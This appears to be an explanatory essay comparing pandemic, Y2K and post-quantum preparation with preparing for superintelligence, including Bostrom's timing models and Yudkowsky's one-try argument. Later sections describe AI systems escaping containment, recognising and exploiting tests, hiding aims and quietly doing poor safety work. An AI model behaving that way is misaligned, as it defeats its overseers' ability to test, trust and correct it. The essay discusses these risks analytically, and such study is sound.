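They could move so fast because much of the work was done before Covid appeared. Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020) introduces one of the scientists who led that work. Corbett's team had been using MERS, a deadly coronavirus discovered in 2012, to practise making vaccines against the whole coronavirus family. Coronaviruses use a spike-shaped protein to enter cells, and the protein changes shape in the process. The immune system blocks the virus best after exposure to the spike in its original shape, but the protein is unstable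 and tends to change too early. Researchers had discovered that two small changes to the MERS spike kept it in its original shape. The same changes worked on the virus that causes SARS, so the researchers tried them on the new coronavirus.

Other scientists had spent decades learning how to use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that gives cells instructions for making a protein. Producing the protein itself at the standard needed for human trials typically takes more than a year, but manufacturers can make mRNA in weeks. They mainly have to change the instructions to target another virus.

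Moderna's vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech received emergency authorisation in the United States in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists released the sequence. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports that they were 94.1 and 95 percent effective, respectively, in large trials. Because these trials compared vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people, the evidence that this preparation worked is much stronger than the evidence for shelters or pandemic plans.

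The vaccine research was useful because it didn't depend on guessing which virus would come next. Researchers had studied features that related viruses share, and a vaccine-making method that could work for many of those viruses. Many American plans, by contrast, assumed a flu pandemic, and some of the measures in them, such as stockpiling flu drugs, didn't help against a coronavirus. Covid also spread readily from people without symptoms, which made it harder to contain by isolating the sick.

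The research also needed fewer people to cooperate at the start. A small group of scientists could design the vaccine in a day because they already knew how. The pandemic plans needed federal agencies, 50 states and thousands of hospitals to agree on what to do while politicians argued about whether the danger was serious. Later stages of the vaccine effort needed much more cooperation and money, and the US government paid for millions of vaccine doses before it knew whether any of them worked.

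Luck also mattered. The SARS and MERS outbreaks had alerted scientists to the danger of coronaviruses, and the spike protein turned out to be a fairly easy vaccine target, whereas four decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine. Vaccine research also could not replace masks, tests and competent leadership in the first year. About 300,000 Americans had died of Covid by the time the first people in the country outside the trials were vaccinated.

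AI researchers can practise on today's models, as Corbett's team practised on MERS. The MERS virus was similar enough to the new coronavirus for the same two changes to work on both, but nobody knows whether methods that work on today's language models would also work on a superintelligence.

### How readiness decays

Governments often pay for preparation just after a crisis and stop before the next one. In 2014 Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola, and some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. President Obama's White House set up a permanent team for global health security. President Trump's administration closed it as a separate unit in 2018 and moved its work elsewhere.

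In 2006, when bird flu was in the news, California spent more than $200 million on three mobile hospitals, about 50 million high-grade masks and 2,400 ventilators. Five years later, during a budget crisis, it stopped maintaining them to save just $5.8 million a year. By 2020 the mobile hospitals were gone. The federal government handed out tens of millions of masks from its own stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

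The vaccine research is now losing support too. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It said that other kinds of vaccine were safer and worked better against respiratory viruses, but many scientists disagreed. Other countries and companies still develop mRNA vaccines, but the United States has become less able to repeat its success with vaccines in 2020.

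International preparation has moved slowly. WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left out the details of one important part. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies made from them. Governments can't begin ratifying the agreement until they finish this part. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and will not be part of the agreement.

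World leaders have at least admitted the problem. The July draft of a UN declaration, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), had them say that the world was "still insufficiently prepared" for a pandemic. Shortly before the leaders met in September, Cullinan found that a draft contained few practical steps. The WHO (2026) welcomed the declaration's adoption in October.

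That month, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparation as "biodefence", a part of national security, instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies would profit from such spending, but the idea has some merit, because voters expect armies to cost money even in peacetime. Switzerland protected its shelter programme differently, by legally requiring builders and homeowners to pay for most of the places, so the programme did not depend on politicians renewing its budget every year.

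## What do the year 2000 bug and quantum computers show about preparing for a deadline?

The planners of Crimson Contagion couldn't know when the next pandemic would begin. Programmers in the 1990s knew their deadline to the second, because many computers would get the date wrong from midnight on 31 December 1999. Today's programmers are preparing for a quantum computer that could break much of the encryption on the internet, but nobody knows when anyone will build one. Comparing the two cases shows how much a known date helps and what else preparation depends on.

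### The two-digit year

Computer storage was very expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. Few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains how the shortcut caused errors. A program that worked out ages by subtraction would give someone born in 1965 the right age in 1999,

99 − 65 = 34,

but the wrong one in 2000:

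00 − 65 = −65.

Programs that sorted dates or checked whether something had expired would go wrong in the same way. Some failed before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona in the United States, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Engineers could repair a program by changing every year to four digits, but then they also had to change every file and every other program that exchanged data with it. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This worked only for dates through 2019. Many companies replaced their old systems instead.

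A known date did not make people start early. Programmers had discussed the year 2000 bug since the 1980s, but a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that only 15 percent of senior managers were fully aware of it and 8 percent of the organisations had done a full audit. The New York Stock Exchange, which did start early, took seven years to finish. President Clinton set up a national council in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, and the United Nations helped create an international centre a year later.

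The year 2000 deadline made people finish their preparations because nobody could postpone it. Auditors also warned companies that they might not approve accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) eventually worked with officials in more than 170 countries. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the US cost at about $100 billion and cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion.

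### What still went wrong

Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, but engineers fixed most of them quickly. Fifteen nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States shut down. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Some of the damage came from the repairs. A botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and an Australian utility that had hurriedly replaced its systems could not send accurate bills and ran out of money.

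One failure did lasting harm. From January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who should have been classed as high-risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the condition.

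### Was the work necessary?

Just before the deadline, 59 percent of Americans told Gallup that the warnings were a necessary precaution, and 38 percent called them an overreaction. After the quiet New Year, many people decided that the danger had been a myth. This is the preparedness paradox, and the year 2000 bug is probably its best-known example. But the paradox doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong, because they had predicted a quiet January.

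One of those sceptics, the Australian economist John Quiggin, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Eastern Europe almost ignored the bug. Official and private bodies in English-speaking countries warned travellers to stay away from such places, but nothing serious happened there. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also had few problems. Quiggin would have worked hard on systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing programs only after they went wrong.

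He also thinks the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to happen that year, which implied about 1.9 times as many (65/35) in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so he argues that the best forecast for 2000 was zero critical failures. The argument is weaker for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, because Gartner expected their failures to come in a burst at midnight as 2000 began.

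Fear of the chips faded only shortly before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 suggested that only 0.001 percent would. If there were seven billion such chips in the world, as a British government report estimated, the forecast had fallen from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. By then companies had only weeks left and had already paid for most of the checking.

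Defenders of the effort reply that countries like Italy benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent their repairs to customers everywhere, and multinational firms fixed their systems in the countries where they operated. Automated tools also made repairs much cheaper, cutting the cost per line of code from $1–$2 in 1996 to a few cents. Repairing a 300,000-line program would have cost $450,000 at $1.50 a line, but $9,000 at three cents.

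Quiggin answers that if late starters could rely on everyone else, Australia should have started late too. That would have been good advice for Australia alone, but it would not have worked if every country had followed it, because somebody had to write the repairs and develop the tools.

Italy also did more than Quiggin suggests. One estimate put its spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines served as a rough measure of how many computer systems a country had. But figures from other countries support him. Spending per line ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the International Y2K Cooperation Center found no serious disruption of critical services in any country. Some failures abroad may have gone unreported, though a collapse of electricity or banking would have been hard to hide.

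The best evidence that some of the work was needed comes from tests, which showed what would have failed without repairs. Engineers could set a computer's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watch what happened. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward, its computers could not read the date and shut down the reactor. In a test at a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The British army discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

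Tests also show why the work looked wasteful. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, and only about three of those (4 percent) had a fault. Kraft had to check them all because a faulty controller could undercook food, and nobody knew in advance which ones were faulty. Checking that many devices would have been much harder to justify if a fault could do little harm.

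Both sides would therefore have repaired reactors and missiles in advance. They disagree mainly about ordinary office systems, where Quiggin has the better case. Fixing systems only after they fail works when someone notices the failure and can correct it. That is true of an absurd bill for a video but not of the Down's syndrome tests, which met neither condition.

Nobody can say what share of the money was well spent, because no government carefully compared the costs with the benefits. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report. Quiggin blames the incentives. Officials risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they recommended waiting and something failed, but if they spent too much, they could always credit the spending for the lack of disasters. He suggests formally assigning someone to argue against the consensus, and evaluating such programmes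 afterwards. Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind after twenty-five years. Defenders of the work often did it themselves (Thomas led a consultancy's year 2000 business), and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen.

### Why a quantum computer would break encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. Public-key encryption makes this possible. Anyone can use the bank's public key to lock a message, but only the bank's private key can unlock it. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains a huge number made by multiplying two prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key, but finding them for a number more than 600 digits long would take an ordinary computer far too long to be practical.

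In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a quantum computer could use to do it quickly. It works by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, multiply 7 by itself again and again, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

so the pattern repeats every four steps. Take half of four, which is two, and calculate 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5, which are the two primes. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries another.) The hard part with a 600-digit number is finding how long the pattern is, and a large quantum computer could do that.

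Shor's method also breaks the other main kind of public-key encryption, which uses elliptic curves. It breaks digital signatures too, which prove that a message or a software update comes from the right sender. Encryption Consulting (2026) says the risk is mostly to these public-key systems. Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much less vulnerable.

Nobody has demonstrated a quantum computer large enough to break widely used encryption. But spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists, which security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". Information that has to stay secret for decades may therefore already be at risk. *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) quotes the quantum physicist Shohini Ghose as saying that the day such a machine arrives "is, in a sense, in the past".

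### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has enough time. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to switch to safer encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. If

x + y > z,

it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs eight years to switch, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away. Then x + y is 25 + 8 = 33, which is more than 15. A record sent just before the switch ends in year eight should stay secret until year 33, but a spy who stored it could read it in year 15, 18 years too early. Starting now would still protect everything the hospital sends after the switch. A shop that also needs eight years to switch, but whose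 card details must stay secret for only three, gets 3 + 8 = 11, so it could wait up to four years before starting.

Because z is unknown, a planner has to ask how likely the machine is to arrive within x + y years. Planners face a similar problem with AI programmes that have to be ready before an unknown date. The hospital doesn't need a precise forecast, because it should start now unless it is confident that the machine is more than 33 years away. Two experts, one expecting the machine in 10 years and the other in 25, should give the hospital the same advice.

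### A 19-year programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed this reasoning and started long before anyone had a suitable machine. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit algorithms that quantum computers could not break. Researchers spent years attacking one another's proposals, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

Putting the new methods into use takes longer still. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems with them. According to The Hacker News (2026), agencies must change how these systems agree on keys by the end of 2030 and change their digital signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier target for the whole government was 2035. NIST published its final plan for the transition on 27 October, and The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) reports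 that 2035 remains the target for other federal systems. That is 19 years after the programme's first invitation.

Other governments are also hurrying. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows deadlines in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep moving them earlier. This suggests that officials think a quantum computer that can break current encryption may come sooner than they used to expect. Anthropic's researchers also wrote in July that the expected wait for such a machine is getting shorter. But a deadline is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a government may bring a deadline forward because suppliers are slow.

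Adoption is uneven. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a study in which MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that companies were already selling products with the new key exchange but that signatures lagged behind. This order makes some sense, because stored messages are at risk now, while a forger cannot fake a signature without a working quantum computer. Cloudflare, which says about a quarter of the internet flows through it, began exploring the new methods in 2017, seven years before the standards were ready.

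The new signatures are also large. A signature under one of the new standards takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common version of RSA (Regenscheid 2026, slides from a talk on NIST's plans). The extra size hardly matters on a laptop, but it could be a serious problem for satellite navigation signals or for cars that send each other short warnings.

### Remedies that failed late

Some of the proposed replacements turned out to be weak against ordinary computers. In 2022, six years after NIST's invitation, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a laptop.

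The signature scheme HAWK failed after its kind of design had received even more scrutiny. NIST had asked for additional signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. NIST published its report on the second round in May 2026. In June, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours of work and cost about $100,000.

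HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack easier, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea too soon, and another found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or by a factor of

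2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million.

Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but its designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of its appeal. They withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

No bank or government had to change anything, because nobody was using HAWK yet. The attack also does not work on NIST's other candidates. The competition was meant to find weak designs before people depended on them, and it did so here. NIST had also sensibly kept several designs under consideration. But the approved standards have passed the same kind of human review that HAWK passed, and nobody has proved them secure. Anthropic expects AI to find flaws in other understudied ciphers.

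Organisations can protect themselves by making their encryption easy to replace, which NIST calls crypto agility. A company that can swap one algorithm for another in a week loses little if the first one fails. The same approach would have made the year 2000 bug much cheaper to fix. Thomas argues that if programmers had kept the date-handling code in one well-defined part of each program, they could have changed it easily.

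### How superintelligence differs

| | Year 2000 bug | Quantum computers | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| How it would cause harm | Known | Known | Disputed |
| Remedy | Known | New standards, which might have flaws | None that researchers agree on |
| How to test the remedy | Set the clock forward | Attack it with every known method | Try it on weaker AI |

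Cryptographers have been able to prepare for quantum computers without knowing when they will arrive, largely because they know what the machines would do. Shor described the attack decades before anyone could carry it out, so NIST could specify exactly what the new algorithms had to withstand. Nobody can write an equally precise specification for a safe superintelligence, and a competition like NIST's would be hard to judge without one.

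The quantum programme will also take 19 years in total, even with a clear target. A programme for superintelligence that began today and took as long would finish in 2045, seven years after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

Late starters handled the year 2000 bug well because others had already built the tools and most failures were small and easy to correct. Losing control of a superintelligence would be a large failure and hard to correct.

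A quantum computer running Shor's method would also attack in only one way, however well people prepared, but a superintelligence that wanted to escape its limits could search for new weaknesses in whatever people had built to contain it. For two years, HAWK's reviewers missed a flaw that an AI much less capable than a superintelligence found in 60 hours, so years of human review would not be enough to show that a safeguard against superintelligence was sound.

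## Does the science of AI safety have to mature first?

Nobody was using HAWK when its flaw was found, so its designers could withdraw it. The developers of a superintelligence may not be able to do the same. Some people conclude that the science of AI safety has to mature before anyone builds one. Others think the science can't mature until researchers have something close to a superintelligence to study.

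### The "only one try" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the best-known case for waiting in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Before the gap, engineers can watch an AI go wrong and change it, but afterwards the AI could resist any change and would succeed if it tried to kill people. Engineers can therefore test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work "after the gap, on the first try", as quoted in Adler's review of the book.

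According to the book's online supplement, reproduced in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the hard part is that alignment has to carry over from conditions where the AI can't yet win to conditions where it can. An AI that can't yet win has good reason to behave well whatever it wants. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, when the borrower can tell the difference.

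Yudkowsky also gives examples from spaceflight. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992. Its engineers understood the physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground. They still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. It had been weightless for 11 months, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and the best guess is that fuel vapour leaked into the pipes during that time and exploded when the engine restarted.

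Engineers designed an earlier Mars lander, Viking 1, to receive new software by radio so that they could fix mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. An AI company that plans to fix problems after release could likewise make a mistake that disables its means of fixing them.

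This argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the book's disaster scenario involves AIs that can't improve themselves much. Slower progress gives researchers more time to experiment, but once AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, the first serious mistake could still leave them no chance to correct it.

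Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly by refusing hopeless ones. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, the engineer would say no, because science has no good theory of what a working one would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

### Can researchers learn enough beforehand?

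Dario Amodei distrusts theories about AI from people who don't build it. He writes that they badly misjudge how often neat arguments about AI turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this passage in *Full speed ahead!* and answers that if laboratory experience has shown Amodei why the gloomy predictions will fail, he should explain the reasons in detail.

Amodei's view has some historical support. Theorists in 2014 could not study large language models like today's because nobody had built one. According to the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggests that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn what works.

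Yudkowsky denies that he ever wanted to rely on pure theory. He accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, and Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical attempt. They disagree about whether those lessons will be enough. Yudkowsky's example is France, which learned a lot from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he thinks would easily have held in that war. In 1940 German troops went through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected any attack to be slow, and France had no second try.

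Neither side can settle by analogy whether safety methods would carry over to a superintelligence. Kizzmekia Corbett's team learned enough from the MERS virus to design a Covid vaccine in a day, but NASA didn't learn enough from its earlier probes to get Mars Observer into orbit. The risk of failure on a single try would be 5 percent if the methods had a 95 percent chance of carrying over, but 90 percent if they had a 10 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a failure could be final, but they need other arguments to show that it is likely.

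Societies also can't assume that more years of safety research would help much. If researchers can learn the important lessons only from systems close to superintelligence, a long wait before building those systems might do little to reduce the risk. How long to wait therefore depends on how quickly the research makes superintelligence safer.

### When a 97 percent risk is worth taking

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long people should want to wait before building superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

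The average person has about 40 years left to live. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone's chance that low, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

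(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives

1 − x > 0.029,

so x must be below about 0.97. On these assumptions, launching raises average life expectancy even if it has a 96 percent chance of killing everybody.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 percent. Bostrom told a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this calculation, which leaves out a great deal. For example, it compares launching now only with never launching, although people could also wait for the risk to fall.

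### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes the option of delaying the launch of superintelligence. Let P be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety research reduces it at a rate r per year. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

Waiting a short time has two benefits. It lowers the risk at a rate of r × P, and people live through that time, each year of which is worth m₁ of a 1,400-year life. But people also die at a rate of m₀ while they wait, and each of them loses a long life that a launch would have given them with probability 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

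r × P + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P).

It stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at p₀, the best delay is the time it takes to fall that far:

t = ln(p₀/P) / r.

If p₀ is already below P, the model recommends launching at once. (For research that cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a yearly cut of 10 percent makes r about 0.105.)

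The table gives the best delays for three starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

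Both very slow and very fast safety research favour an early launch. Suppose the risk from launching is 20 percent. If research cuts that risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and 80 percent of them would have gained from a launch, which is a loss of 2 percentage points. If research cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, one year removes almost all of it, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delays make sense when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

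In Bostrom's model, slow progress in safety research is a reason to go ahead with superintelligence, unless the risk is very high, because people alive today would die before the research helped them. People who say that the science must mature first generally think slow progress is a reason to wait longer.

But when safety research is slow, the model's answers depend heavily on its other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay returns to zero, and if people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, it becomes 4.4 years. When research halves the risk every year, the same changes only move the delay between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The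 model is therefore most useful when safety research is fast, but nobody has measured how fast it is.

### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that research would reduce the risk at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to guess how it will work. Once they have it, they can examine the actual system and get it to help them. He expects a burst of progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

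In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes possible, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The share of the risk that remains after those 1.3 years is

0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52.

A pause of 1.3 years would remove nearly half of the risk. If the pause came before AGI, when the risk falls by 5 percent a year, it would remove only about 6 percent.

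Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could get AGI immediately, they should get it and then pause for 1.3 years.

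Bostrom assumed the numbers for the windfall, and no experiment supports them. The model also treats AGI as harmless until its developers launch it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI able to do most of the safety research might also be able to escape while people were studying it. If they are right, the pause would have to come earlier, when researchers would have less to learn from the system.

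### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's model gives no weight to the loss of the future people who would never be born if everyone died. Häggström finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

In the comments on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 percent instead of 19. Each person would have roughly a one in four chance of dying during the wait, but many parents would probably make that sacrifice.

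Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter. He thinks they may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and rejects the idea that the danger of extinction deserves special moral weight, which it traces to another of Bostrom's essays. Someone who agrees with that rejection can accept the shorter delays, but a government that cares even moderately about its citizens' descendants should not accept them.

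Häggström also thinks most people would reject the gamble if asked. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told a critic with a similar complaint that people can study the trade-offs regardless of who makes the final decision. That is true of a patient, who can read about an operation and then refuse it, but most people have no such say over what AI companies build.

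### Other ways to live longer

The argument for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall to those of healthy young adults as soon as AGI becomes possible. The best pause for a 50 percent risk in the scenario above would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the risk were 80 percent and people cared more about the distant future, it would be 22 years.

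Critics complain that Bostrom treats this only as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The paper also leaves out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom answered that few people want cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. He thinks AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

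If ordinary medicine could add even 20 years to people's lives, they would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of when medicine will do that, so Bostrom can't rule out longer delays by assuming that superintelligence is the only cure.

### Pausing in the middle of a race

A pause just before launch would come when the pressure to continue was strongest. Bostrom would prefer the leading company to pause for safety work until a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is at most a few months ahead. A lead of 3.6 months would be just long enough for the first burst of research, which removes about 30 percent of the risk in his scenarios. The full 1.3-year pause would require agreement from rivals and probably governments.

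He suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Judging by the history of nuclear inspections, such an agreement would be slow to negotiate, so governments would have to start well before AGI arrived. Hurrying towards AGI would leave them less time. The two parts of Bostrom's advice therefore conflict unless somebody arranges the pause beforehand.

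Bostrom warns that pausing can also backfire. If companies paused too early and the pause seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to secret military projects or to less cautious countries. A temporary ban could become permanent, which he would also consider a disaster.

### The science in 2026

Safety research has to show how an AI will behave as well as improve that behaviour. In a later version of Bostrom's model, developers test the system repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. He assumes that a system with a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails half of its tests. In reality, a dangerous AI that recognised it was being tested might pass every time.

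The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in February that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. It warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

Häggström points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, that today's models are beginning to recognise their situation. A misaligned superintelligence with that ability might hide its aims or capabilities.

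Researchers have at least noticed this problem in systems that people can still correct, as Christiano expected. They still need tests that a model can't recognise or exploit.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might offer a way around the problem. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in it, because it could let people see that an AI was going wrong while they could still stop it. If Yudkowsky is right that people understand little about language models, the research is still far from making that possible.

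### Can AI do the missing research?

If AI could finish safety research in a few weeks, people would not need to develop the science years in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some other problems to a future AI, but people have to make progress on alignment before they can trust its answers.

The best reason for optimism comes from mathematics, where AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years earlier than the median AI researcher had expected. The AI-assisted attack on HAWK is a closer parallel to safety research because both involve looking for weaknesses in safeguards.

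Safety research would still have to speed up a lot. Suppose the missing research would take ten years at the old pace. With the 1.7-times speedup that Lifland and colleagues estimated for AI progress in general, it would take almost six years. To fit into a 1.3-year pause, it would have to go nearly eight times as fast. AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more powerful. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the deadline arrives in half the time, so safety researchers gain nothing. They gain only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up the other research, or if companies stop the other research for a while.

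Mathematical proofs are also easier to verify than claims about AI safety. A computer can check a proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was careless or dishonest. On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the safety goal as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. No one has turned that goal into a statement that a computer could check, and testing whether a superintelligence meets it could kill the experimenters. People would have to judge an AI's arguments for safety themselves, and they might accept a bad one because it was persuasive.

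An AI might also do poor work without admitting it. An open research question has no known answer to check the work against, so reviewers might mistake a weak result for an honest failure. The problem would be even harder to detect if the AI were better at the subject than its reviewers.

Some safety research is easier to check. Researchers can hide a fault in a model and see whether an AI finds it. They can also ask an AI to predict a model's behavior from its inner workings, then run the model and compare. AI could speed up this work a great deal without anyone having to trust it. But the results would come from systems that can't yet overpower people, so researchers would still need a reason to expect the results to hold for a system that could.

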